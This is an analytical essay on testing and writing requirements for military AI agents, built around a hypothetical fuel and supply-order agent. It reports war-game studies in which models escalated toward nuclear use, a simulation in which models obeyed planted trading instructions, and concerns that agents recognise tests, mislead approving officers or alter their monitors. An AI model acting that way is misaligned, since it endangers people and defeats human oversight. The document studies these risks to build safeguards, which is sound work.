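Accuracy tests would not detect strategic misuse. When Michigan's automated system wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud, some of them went bankrupt or lost their homes. Comparing the system's decisions with correctly decided cases could have exposed that flaw. But if officials had wanted to cut off benefits to a particular group, a system that picked out exactly that group would have passed a test of whether it did what its users wanted.

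Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that companies supplying persuasive AI could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access. A tester could check for this by having a model argue each side of an issue and comparing the effects. But the result would apply only to the version tested, and the company could change the model the next day.

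Insider misuse is easier to test than its absence from these designs suggests. In the supply-order example, hazard 10 was an authorized user who diverts supplies through plausible orders. The staff could ask 40 experienced officers to try to divert 200 tires in a simulated ordering system. A random half would use the agent, and the rest would use the old forms. Auditors who didn't know which orders were false would then look for them. The share of diversions they missed in each group would estimate p₁ and p₀, although a trial with 40 officers would detect only a large difference. This trial is much harder to arrange when the suspect is the owner or the government, because the testers may work for the suspect.

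### Can a model tested alone be safe or unsafe?

Some critics think no model should be called "safe against misuse." A request, like the order for 200 tires, can be honest or corrupt for reasons the model has no access to. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for testing AI in the setting where people use it. To assess misinformation, for instance, a tester can check a model's output for accuracy, but needs experiments to learn whether people believe it and a study of the surrounding media to learn whether it spreads. The paper cites a review which found that by December 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

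The biology trial supports the critics. Leading models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave beginners no clear advantage in completing the core sequence. Testing a model alone can also understate the risk, since an attacker with some skill might get much more out of the model than it achieves by itself. So a buyer can't correct the score from such a test just by assuming that real users will do worse.

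AISI concedes much of this. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access to a network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. But defenders can act on a capability result before anyone knows how much harm the capability will add. After the Zero Energy tests, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. He expects open-weight models to have the same capability during 2027, when a developer's safeguards will no longer be an obstacle. He also cautioned that the tests do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

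The critics are right that testing a model alone can't establish that it is safe, because safety depends on who uses the model and what defenses they face. Such a test can support the narrower claim that the model can break into a certain kind of network if nobody intervenes, which is reason enough to restrict access or strengthen the network. Likewise, if the supply-order agent can write a convincing justification for tires that nobody needs, the staff should have a second officer check the motor pool, even if they don't know whether anyone plans to steal the tires.

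## Testing for systemic effects

The last hazard in the supply-order table was that many staffs rely on one model and make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten units use the agent, and each unit's agent has passed a test showing that it makes a serious fuel error on 1 percent of days (the numbers are invented). Errors with local causes, such as a clerk's typing mistake in one unit's stock report, would occur independently, but an error in the shared model, such as a vendor update that misreads a date format, would make all ten agents fail on the same day.

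| Ten units, each failing on 1 percent of days | Independent failures | Fully shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of units failing per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails on a given day | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.011% (once in 24 years) | 1% (once in 100 days) |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% (once in 100 days) |

When units share a model, the force has bad days less often, but those days are much worse. A unit that runs short of fuel can usually borrow from a neighbor, but not if the neighbor's agent made the same mistake that morning. Testing one agent gives the same result, 1 percent, in both columns, so the accepting official can't tell from the test which column describes the force.

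### Correlated failure

Giving the units different models is a useful precaution only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

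Some of this agreement may occur only because some questions are hard. Two students can miss the same difficult exam question without one copying from the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed similar data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. The correlations shrank substantially, and some turned slightly negative. But the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers, so a weakness shared by all the models would also make a question appear hard. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

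Tieman and Markou tested 38 newer models on ten benchmarks in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They compared each pair's shared errors with how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers, to account for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, pairs with the most similar patterns in their writing averaged 0.17, compared with 0.09 for the least similar pairs. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the correction uses each model's overall error rate, which only partly accounts for question difficulty.

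A similar problem affects a result in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. Error here means the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always said "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any view of the world.

Ten units that run short on the same day are in trouble whatever the cause of the correlation, but the cause affects the commander's remedy. If the models share a flaw from their training, a different kind of model might help. If the situation is hard for any model, the units need a person or a simple rule as a backup. Buying from a second vendor may achieve nothing, because both vendors may be selling the same underlying model, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out about insurers. The same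 paper notes that sharing a model also has an advantage, because one repair reaches every user.

Testers could check for correlated failure with little extra work. Suppose they run two agents through the same 1,000 situations, and each fails ten. If the failures were unrelated, the agents would share only 0.1 failures on average. If they share eight, the units need to know about the overlap. The testers only have to keep the result for each situation, not just the pass rate, and give those results to someone who can see both programs.

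### A population under test

Researchers have also tested whole populations of models. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, start from a formula for how well individual errors cancel out. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, then

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Averaging trades across more agents reduces the variance from their independent variation, but not from the variation they share. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and adding models could not reduce it below 0.010. The average of ten such models would therefore still have 53 percent of one model's variance, compared with 10 percent if they were independent.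 Even an unlimited number would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent models would.

When the models in a pair were more capable, they were more strongly correlated with each other, which is why Ross and colleagues warn that better models can make a riskier system. But they had only 21 pairs, formed from seven models. Each model's quirks therefore affect six pairs, which makes the statistical evidence weaker than it would be from 21 independent pairs.

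They then let models trade in a simulated market. When the models had accurate information, the market price followed the true value more closely as they replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another version, every model received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When models made up the whole market, the average pricing error grew to between five and seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured obedience to planted instructions. An enemy could still try this on supply staffs by planting one false report that all their agents read. Agents can also influence one another directly, as they did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

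### Escalation between rivals

Escalation needs at least two sides, so researchers study it mostly through simulated crises. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), models that are now long out of date played invented nations. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues recount in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

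In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two cases a random accident built into the game had raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

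The 95 percent figure may overstate actual nuclear use. It appears to include every action at or above a certain rung on the ladder of options, and threatening a strategic strike ranks above tactical use. Claude once chose that threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use." The games also encouraged aggression. One leader had a risk-tolerant character, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games for comparison, and Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial."

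Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and the wording to collect 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8 and 23 percent of the time. Almost all of these choices were threats, and each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers. The answers were also unstable. A model asked the same question five times gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

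A choice that is rare in any single decision can occur in many long crises. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, 45 percent of games that long would include it. Real decisions aren't independent, because each side reacts to the other, and a test made up of single questions leaves out those reactions. In Payne's games, opponents responded to a nuclear move by de-escalating only a quarter of the time.

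The wording and setting of a test also affect its results. Jensen and colleagues found a nuclear-option rate of 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. That experiment deliberately made launching the winning move, so the rates are weak evidence about real crises, but the difference suggests that an English-language test may not apply to an ally's staff who work in another language.

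These studies are reasonable evidence that models' advice on escalation is inconsistent and sometimes aggressive, but much weaker evidence that AI will make real crises escalate faster. None of them put a human leader between the advice and the decision, and a turn in a game doesn't correspond to a set number of hours. An exercise with human commanders could address both gaps by giving half of them a model's advice and comparing how quickly and forcefully the two groups act.

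### Operators' skill and pressure to field early

Officers who no longer draft fuel orders may lose the ability to draft one or to recognize a bad one. The studies of correlation and escalation couldn't detect this because they included no operators. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists users' over-reliance among the risks that benchmark tasks rarely bring out naturally, but it doesn't measure skill loss.

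A single staff could measure whether its officers catch fewer errors after working with an AI agent. Before the staff starts using the agent, a supervisor plants errors in draft orders and records how many the officers catch. Six months later, the supervisor repeats the test with the agent switched off. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 70 percent, the supervisor would need about 300 planted errors each time, or ten for each of 30 officers, and more if officers differ widely in skill. Testing a second staff that doesn't use the agent would help rule out other causes, such as experienced officers leaving.

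The difficulty is that the acceptance decision comes before the six months begin. Skill loss also makes a shared failure worse. Officers in all ten units may recover from a faulty update the same day if they can still draft orders by hand, but if none of them can, they have to wait for the vendor.

Competitive pressure to field early is harder to measure. In the 2024 games, models played nations, so the resulting arms races are poor evidence of how procurement offices behave. Hegseth expressed the pressure openly in his January 2026 memorandum, but the memorandum doesn't show how much testing any program dropped as a result. A better study would compare planned and actual test days, and the number of waived requirements, before and after a rival announced a new system. Even that comparison could mislead, because programs also cut tests for other reasons, such as cost. Developers also sometimes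 hold a system back despite the pressure, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### One contract, many systems

Acquisition testing starts from a contract for one system. The program manager does not control another program's agent, let alone a rival's.

| Effect | What someone would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Correlated failure | All units that use the same model, on the same inputs |
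| Faster escalation | Leaders and their AI advisers on both sides of a crisis |
| Loss of skill | Operators, before and months after fielding |
| Pressure to field early | Test schedules across programs and rival states |

Finance has the same problem. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats one agent as a model risk and a fleet of agents sharing a model as a financial stability risk, because the fleet's risk may exceed what an institution can tolerate even when every agent looks acceptable.

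Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates, but an audit of one employer's software would not reveal how many applicants got no interview anywhere.

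New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) reports that, according to Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, advocates who asked why the audits left out disability were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Her account is secondhand and concerns a civilian law, but it is unusually direct evidence of measurability bias because difficulty of measurement was the stated reason for the omission.

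Schwartz and colleagues propose studying AI where people actually use it. They distinguish immediate outputs (first-order effects), longer-term consequences of deployment (second-order effects) and broader changes in society (third-order effects). In their scheme, benchmarks measure only first-order effects, test and evaluation can measure second-order effects, and program evaluation, which examines how something works in practice, can measure third-order effects. They want evaluators to consult the people affected, then combine field tests with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. This approach would work well for studying officers' skills but would help less with escalation, because a rival won't give evaluators access to its headquarters.

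*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), by the engineer Hugo Roger Paz, makes a broader criticism. It argues that regulators who sort AI systems by risk assume that causes have proportionate effects, that systems have stable boundaries, and that companies respond to rules predictably. When those assumptions fail, companies can comply while the harm moves elsewhere. The ten units show how the first assumption can fail. Their average number of failures is the same in both columns of the table, but the harm differs, because ten shortages on one day could stop an operation that would survive them if they were spread over a year.

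Paz goes too far in concluding that better risk assessment can't fix this. Ross and colleagues use an ordinary statistical formula with a term for correlation, and it captures the problem of shared errors quite well. Paz's own proposals, mapping how actors interact and simulating policies before adopting them, would also require estimates of quantities like that correlation. His paper makes a general argument without a worked case, so it gives little idea of how much harm regulators have missed.

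### Should testers leave this to others?

There is a good case that these effects don't belong in test requirements. Strategists decide how much risk of escalation a country should accept, commanders practice for crises in exercises, and diplomats negotiate limits with rivals. A program office has neither the authority nor the knowledge for these jobs. It would also struggle to set a pass mark. Jensen and colleagues caution that differences in how models advise different countries may be strategically appropriate, because some states' doctrine includes threatening early nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and they did so through politics rather than testing.

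This argument is persuasive for escalation and competitive pressure. It is much weaker for correlated failure, because diplomats will not discover that ten units get their fuel orders from the same model. Skill loss falls in between, since commanders are responsible for training but may not know which skills their officers have stopped practicing because of the agent.

Even where the division of labor makes sense, it works only if a named office, perhaps the Pentagon's committee on future AI, accepts responsibility in writing for each systemic effect. The office would need a register of which units use which models, including models inside vendors' products. Exercises would have to use the model versions that units have, and include a day when all the models fail together and a crisis in which both sides take advice from models. The office would also need the power to act on what it learned,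 for instance by limiting how many units may depend on one model or by requiring officers to practice without it.

The nuclear pledges cover only the final decision, but a model may already have shaped the assessments and options given to the person who makes it. A reviewer who is told that "strategy handles that" can ask for the name of the office, the register, the report of the last exercise, and one fielding decision that the exercise changed.

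## Writing requirements for hazards that have no agreed test

Three of the supply-order agent's hazards have no ready test, not even a partial one. The agent could lose a standing rule when software condenses its history. An authorized user could divert supplies through plausible orders. Many staffs could make the same mistake at once because they rely on one model. Whoever writes the requirements can leave these hazards out, postpone them until someone develops a test, or require something that an inspector can check without a score.

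### Exclusion and deferral

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled by people. These models have well-established measures, and the manual lists accuracy, precision (the share of detections that are real), recall (the share of real objects detected) and robustness against adversarial inputs. It leaves out generative AI, reinforcement learning and other advanced types until test procedures for them "mature," and the department has set no date for an update.

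This exclusion is defensible. A tester who scored a language-model agent on precision and recall would learn little about whether it stays within its authority, and an official might still take the scores as evidence of safety. With an explicit exclusion, readers at least know that the procedures don't exist yet.

The weakness of the exclusion is that it depends on how a system works, regardless of what it does. There are AI-specific test procedures for a classifier that sorts spare parts, but none for an agent that drafts fuel orders for a war. The agent would still face ordinary tests. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) covers systems and services acquired through the defense acquisition system or by nonstandard routes, and a companion manual covers operational testing of software. Testers following these rules would check whether a representative staff can keep units supplied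 with the agent's help. But no AI-specific procedure would prompt them to check whether the agent still follows a standing rule after 1,000 orders.

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing defers generative AI and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions. Deferral makes sense if the buyer also delays fielding the system, because nobody is exposed to the hazard while testers work on the procedures. If the buyer doesn't delay, deferring the hazard has the same effect as excluding it.

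Neither document appears to have changed since. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries as late as July 10, 2026, shows no change to the manual since it was first issued in December 2024. As of April 2026, the February 2025 guidebook was still the latest entry on testing AI in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. An undated Department of Defense page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, refers readers to the guidebook because formally approved policy is "not yet available."

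Officials plan to revise the general policies on testing weapons, according to the GAO, the audit office of Congress. They are responding to a recommendation that testers have a say in acquisition strategies, so the revisions may not fill the gap on generative AI.

### What the Pentagon fielded meanwhile

Seventeen months after the manual took effect, the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had more than 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 agents, some of which give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, reported these figures to a House subcommittee in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026). The office had trained more than 30,000 people, about one for every 40 users.

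The department has since made the platform mandatory, according to Collins's *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (2026). tportal's *Pao dogovor Pentagona i kompanija* reports that the department has also agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on classified networks.

Other projects are more like the supply-order agent. Stanley described a tool for the US command in the Pacific as "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk." Sustainment is the military term for keeping forces supplied. Another project, Agent Network, is meant to monitor operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which runs events for defense contractors.

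Some of these systems may have undergone thorough tests that the department hasn't published. But an agent built on an existing platform may never go through its own acquisition, so it is unclear when the general instruction would require an operational tester to evaluate it.

In March 2026, the department's innovation unit asked companies for a system that could test any vendor's models, audit agents safely, attack them with hostile prompts, and compare people working with AI against people or AI working alone. The system should also help define a good score, according to Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). This order of events is backward, because hundreds of thousands of people were already using the models while the department was still looking for a way to test them.

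### One body for testing and another for advanced AI

Congress took a third approach in the 2026 defense act, dividing the work between two bodies. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) creates a team under the chief AI officer to write a framework for assessing the Defense Department's models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) assigns a steering committee to study systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach artificial general intelligence. The committee must also develop guardrails to preserve appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse, and consider how people could override AI.

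This division lets the team write tests for current models without first settling how AI will develop. The committee also has authority that a test office lacks, because its members include the deputy secretary and the vice chiefs of the armed services. It could, for instance, limit how many units depend on one model.

Loss of control and misuse may become subjects for long-term study while the test framework covers only performance. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that current systems already pose these hazards. Neither section requires the committee to pass its guardrails to the team, or the team to turn them into requirements. The chief AI officer belongs to both bodies and could connect their work, but the law doesn't require him to.

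The deadlines give him some time. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027, four months before the team's framework. The department must finish assessing its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, the day after the committee's authority expires.

The law requires neither body to publish anything before 2027, so by December 2026 there was no framework or committee report to judge. The committee was due to be established by April 1, 2026, and the team by June 1. But *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30 that the committee had been established or had met, though it notes that the department had no duty to announce it. The committee has no budget or staff of its own, and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. The paper warns that the committee could become a box-checking exercise unless its members or Congress push it.

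The deadlines also lag behind procurement. In June 2026, President Trump gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing process so it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. That period ended about eight months before the assessment framework is due.

Even then, the required assessments will cover only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system whose compromise would be serious, among other conditions. A supply-order agent used by 40 officers would have too few users if the department counts each agent separately, but might qualify if the department counts users across every staff that has the same model. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have few users.

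### Recording what nobody will measure

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a useful minimum in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. It tells organizations to start by measuring the most significant risks, and to document any that they will not or cannot measure. NIST reasons that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low. It also advises organizations to consider ways of tracking risks that don't yet have metrics available.

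Recording unmeasured hazards keeps readers from treating a missing result as a good one, which is the most common misuse of a test report. A fictional entry on the diversion of supplies might read: "We have not measured how often authorized users divert supplies with the agent's help, because existing misuse tests use openly harmful requests. Major Ortiz accepts this risk until June 1. We will review it sooner if an audit finds a diversion." This entry takes a minute to write and gives a reviewer a person to question, a reason to dispute, and a date when the acceptance ends.

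The entry doesn't make the supplies safer, though. To make them safer, the staff needs a requirement that changes what the agent or its users can do.

### Limits on authority and required human decisions

The simplest requirement removes a permission, such as the agent's permission to send orders. An inspector can check that it is gone by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to send an order through every available interface. Nobody has to estimate how often the agent would try to send orders. The limit fails if the inspector overlooks a route, or if the agent can pass work to another program that has the permission. It can also weaken over time, because an officer tired of approving 200 drafts a day may ask for an exception for small orders, then for medium ones.

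Another kind of requirement reserves a decision for a person. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review requires a human to stay "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them. The requirement has no pass mark, and nobody would accept compliance in only 99 percent of cases. The word "informing" extends it beyond the launch order, although a person who merely forwards a model's summary might still count as being in the loop.

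The only way to check a policy like this is through the procedures that implement it. For example, the nuclear force has long had a two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a weapon or its critical components. An inspector can watch whether crews follow the rule, but the public has to take most of this on trust.

The Pentagon has written a requirement of this kind for AI too. An instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. An auditor can easily check whether each change has an approver's name on it.

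The approver's name doesn't show that they read the change. Officers approving drafts without reading them is hazard 9 in the supply-order table, and it can affect every requirement for human approval. The best check is a planted-error test like the one described earlier for the supply staff.

### Deciding how much care a program must take

The Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), offers a long-established way to handle failure rates that can't be measured. For hardware, engineers rate a hazard by its severity and probability. The standard calls the probability that a software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, so for software it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has. Severity and control together determine the level of rigor, which is how much analysis and testing the software must undergo.

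| Software's degree of control | Level | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone, and nobody could intervene in time | 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| Acts alone, but a person or separate safeguard has time to intervene | 1 | The same |
| Needs a person or another system to complete the action | 2 | The same, except for analyzing the code |
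| Only supplies information for a decision | 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture, and test safety in depth |

If a fuel shortage could get soldiers killed, the supply-order agent would probably be at level 2, because an officer has to approve each draft. Letting the agent send routine orders by itself would raise it to level 1. An auditor checks compliance by asking for the analyses and test records and judging whether the program chose the right row.

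The standard's most useful feature for AI is that a program must record the software's contribution to risk as high if it leaves level 1 tasks undone. The program manager then has to either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the high risk, which in Pentagon practice must come from the service's acquisition chief. This matters for language models because their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, which engineers can't analyze like ordinary code. Under most test plans there would be nothing to report, but under this standard the program has to record the missing analysis as a high risk, which a senior official has to accept.

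The approach has two weaknesses. A program can do all the required work and still have unsafe software, since nobody has shown that a given level of rigor produces a given failure rate. The classification also depends on the approving officer being a real safeguard. If officers approve everything, the agent belongs at level 1 regardless of its documented level.

### Barriers that engineers can test one at a time

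American nuclear weapons have had to meet even stricter limits since 1968: the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion per weapon lifetime under normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. By the zero-failure calculation, showing by observation alone that a weapon meets the accident limit would take about three million staged accidents without a nuclear detonation.

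An accident in January 1961 showed the need for such limits. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from detonating.

Sandia's engineers responded with design rules that they could check piece by piece:

- Isolation: a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosive.
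- Incompatibility: the switch through that barrier, called a strong link, opens only for a distinctive pattern of signals that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce.
- Inoperability: a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, called a weak link, is built to fail in a fire before the strong link does, which leaves the weapon dead.

Engineers can heat the links in an oven many times, without a warhead, and see which fails first. If each of two barriers fails in one accident in 1,000, both will fail in one accident in a million, provided the failures are independent. Failures were not independent in the separately written programs that Knight and Leveson tested. Independence is easier to defend for barriers that rely on different physical principles, but the one-in-a-million figure still depends on it.

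The supply staff could copy the idea of incompatibility. Suppose the ordering system sends an order only after an officer inserts an identity card and enters a code. The agent can produce any text, including the code, but not the card. It might still persuade the officer to approve a bad order, and engineers can't test an officer's resistance to persuasion the way they test hardware in an oven. The barrier protects against an agent that acts without approval, but the staff needs another safeguard against one that gets approval by misleading people.

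### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that checks a complicated one as it runs and overrides it when it crosses a stated limit. The F-16 fighter has had one since 2014. If the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, the system takes control, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It has saved several pilots, and nobody had to predict how often pilots would lose consciousness. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook includes this kind of architecture for AI.

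For the supply-order agent, the monitor might block any fuel order larger than twice the unit's usual daily consumption, or any order to an address that isn't on an approved list. Because the monitor follows a few written rules, testers can run thousands of forbidden orders through it in an afternoon. They should also count how many legitimate orders it blocks, because staff whose legitimate orders are regularly blocked will find a way to switch it off.

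A monitor can detect only what its designers could define. The corrupt order for 200 tires is within any sensible limit, so the monitor would let it through. The monitor also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. This is a limit on the agent's authority, and an inspector should check it separately.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines evidence of several kinds in one structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required them. One for the supply-order agent might claim that it will not cause a unit to run out of fuel during an operation, and give four reasons:

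- The agent can't send orders, as an inspector confirmed by trying.
- The monitor rejects orders outside set limits, as testers confirmed with 3,000 forbidden ones.
- Officers caught 90 percent of the errors that supervisors planted last month.
- Each unit holds three days of fuel in reserve, so the staff has time to correct a mistake that gets through.

Only two of the four reasons concern what software does, and none requires a failure rate for the agent itself. The safety case should also list what would invalidate it, such as a vendor update or a fall in the share of errors the officers catch. A reviewer checks a safety case by trying to refute it, and the obvious reason to challenge here is the third, because officers who catch 90 percent of errors on a quiet day may catch far fewer during an operation, when the fuel matters most.

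*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that advanced AI is safe into four types. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. METR made the first argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but that argument weakens as models become more capable. The third is hard to support while models can recognize tests. The supply-order case relies on controls, which seems the soundest choice for now because the staff can inspect most of them without the agent's cooperation.

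### Three requirements for the supply-order agent

Requirements for the three hazards without a ready test might look like this. All the numbers are invented.

| Hazard | Requirement | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Loses a standing rule | The ordering system stores the staff's standing rules and rejects drafts that break them. Neither the agent nor any program it delegates to has permission to send orders. | Submits 50 drafts that break a rule, then tries to send an order with the agent's credentials by every route |
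| 10. Authorized user diverts supplies | Different people request, approve and receive each order above $1,000. Every month, an auditor from another unit traces 150 random orders of any size to their destination. | Compares the names in the log and repeats ten of the audits |
| 11. Many staffs make the same mistake | At most half the staffs supporting an operation install a model update in the same week. Once a quarter, each staff drafts a day's orders without the agent. | Compares installation dates across staffs and attends one drill without notice |

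The many numbers in these requirements describe the safeguards, so the staff still won't know how often the agent forgets a rule or how many of its users are dishonest.

The first requirement works for rules that the ordering system can apply, such as "no fuel orders for a cancelled operation." The system can't apply a rule like "use the northern depot if the road looks doubtful." For rules like that, the staff could have software repeat the full list of rules to the agent before every draft, and check the log to confirm that it did. This should help, although an agent can still ignore a rule it has just read.

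The second requirement comes from the two-person rule. A user could keep each order below $1,000 by splitting 200 tires among many small orders, so the audit samples orders of every size. At 200 orders a day, the staff sends about 6,000 a month. If 2 percent of them are diversions, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. The auditor still has to recognize the diversion, and three people who share the proceeds could get around the separation of duties.

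The third requirement would have limited the damage from a faulty update like the one that misread a date format, because half the staffs would still have had the old version and the others could have gone back to it. The requirement would not protect against a flaw that both versions share, so the staffs also practice working without the agent. A single staff can't meet the third requirement because it doesn't control when the others update, so the headquarters running the operation would have to be responsible for meeting it.

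Each requirement must also state what happens if the system fails it. For example, if the inspector manages to send an order with the agent's credentials, the staff stops using the agent until someone closes that route.

### Would anyone enforce them?

A program manager could object that requirements without a measured result are unenforceable and soon become paperwork. There is good evidence for this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October 2026 GAO report on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, which include real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least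 initial steps to follow the tenets.

The office responsible for helping them had filled three of its ten authorized positions, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI.

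But a metric would not have solved most of these problems. As the review's director Alissa Czyz pointed out, the memo that the tenets come from is not a department instruction. An understaffed office would also struggle to check numerical requirements. A contract clause that denies the agent permission to send orders is as enforceable as one that demands 95 percent accuracy, and probably easier to check. The objection is much stronger against a requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a program complies.

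Incentives are a more serious problem. In January 2026, Hegseth gave the chief AI officer's team 30 days to define metrics for how fast projects deploy AI, with reports at least monthly, according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Managers who deploy late will have to explain it every month, but they will have nothing comparable to explain if they drop a requirement to practice without the agent, at least until the model fails. Hegseth's team for removing barriers could also waive all three requirements in the table, since none is in a statute.

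Waivers are sometimes necessary, but a buyer can make them visible. When the department waives its directive on autonomous weapons, Congress requires written notice within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the department should also have to report extensions, so that a temporary waiver doesn't become permanent unnoticed. A supply staff could likewise require each of its waivers to have its commander's signature and an expiry date.

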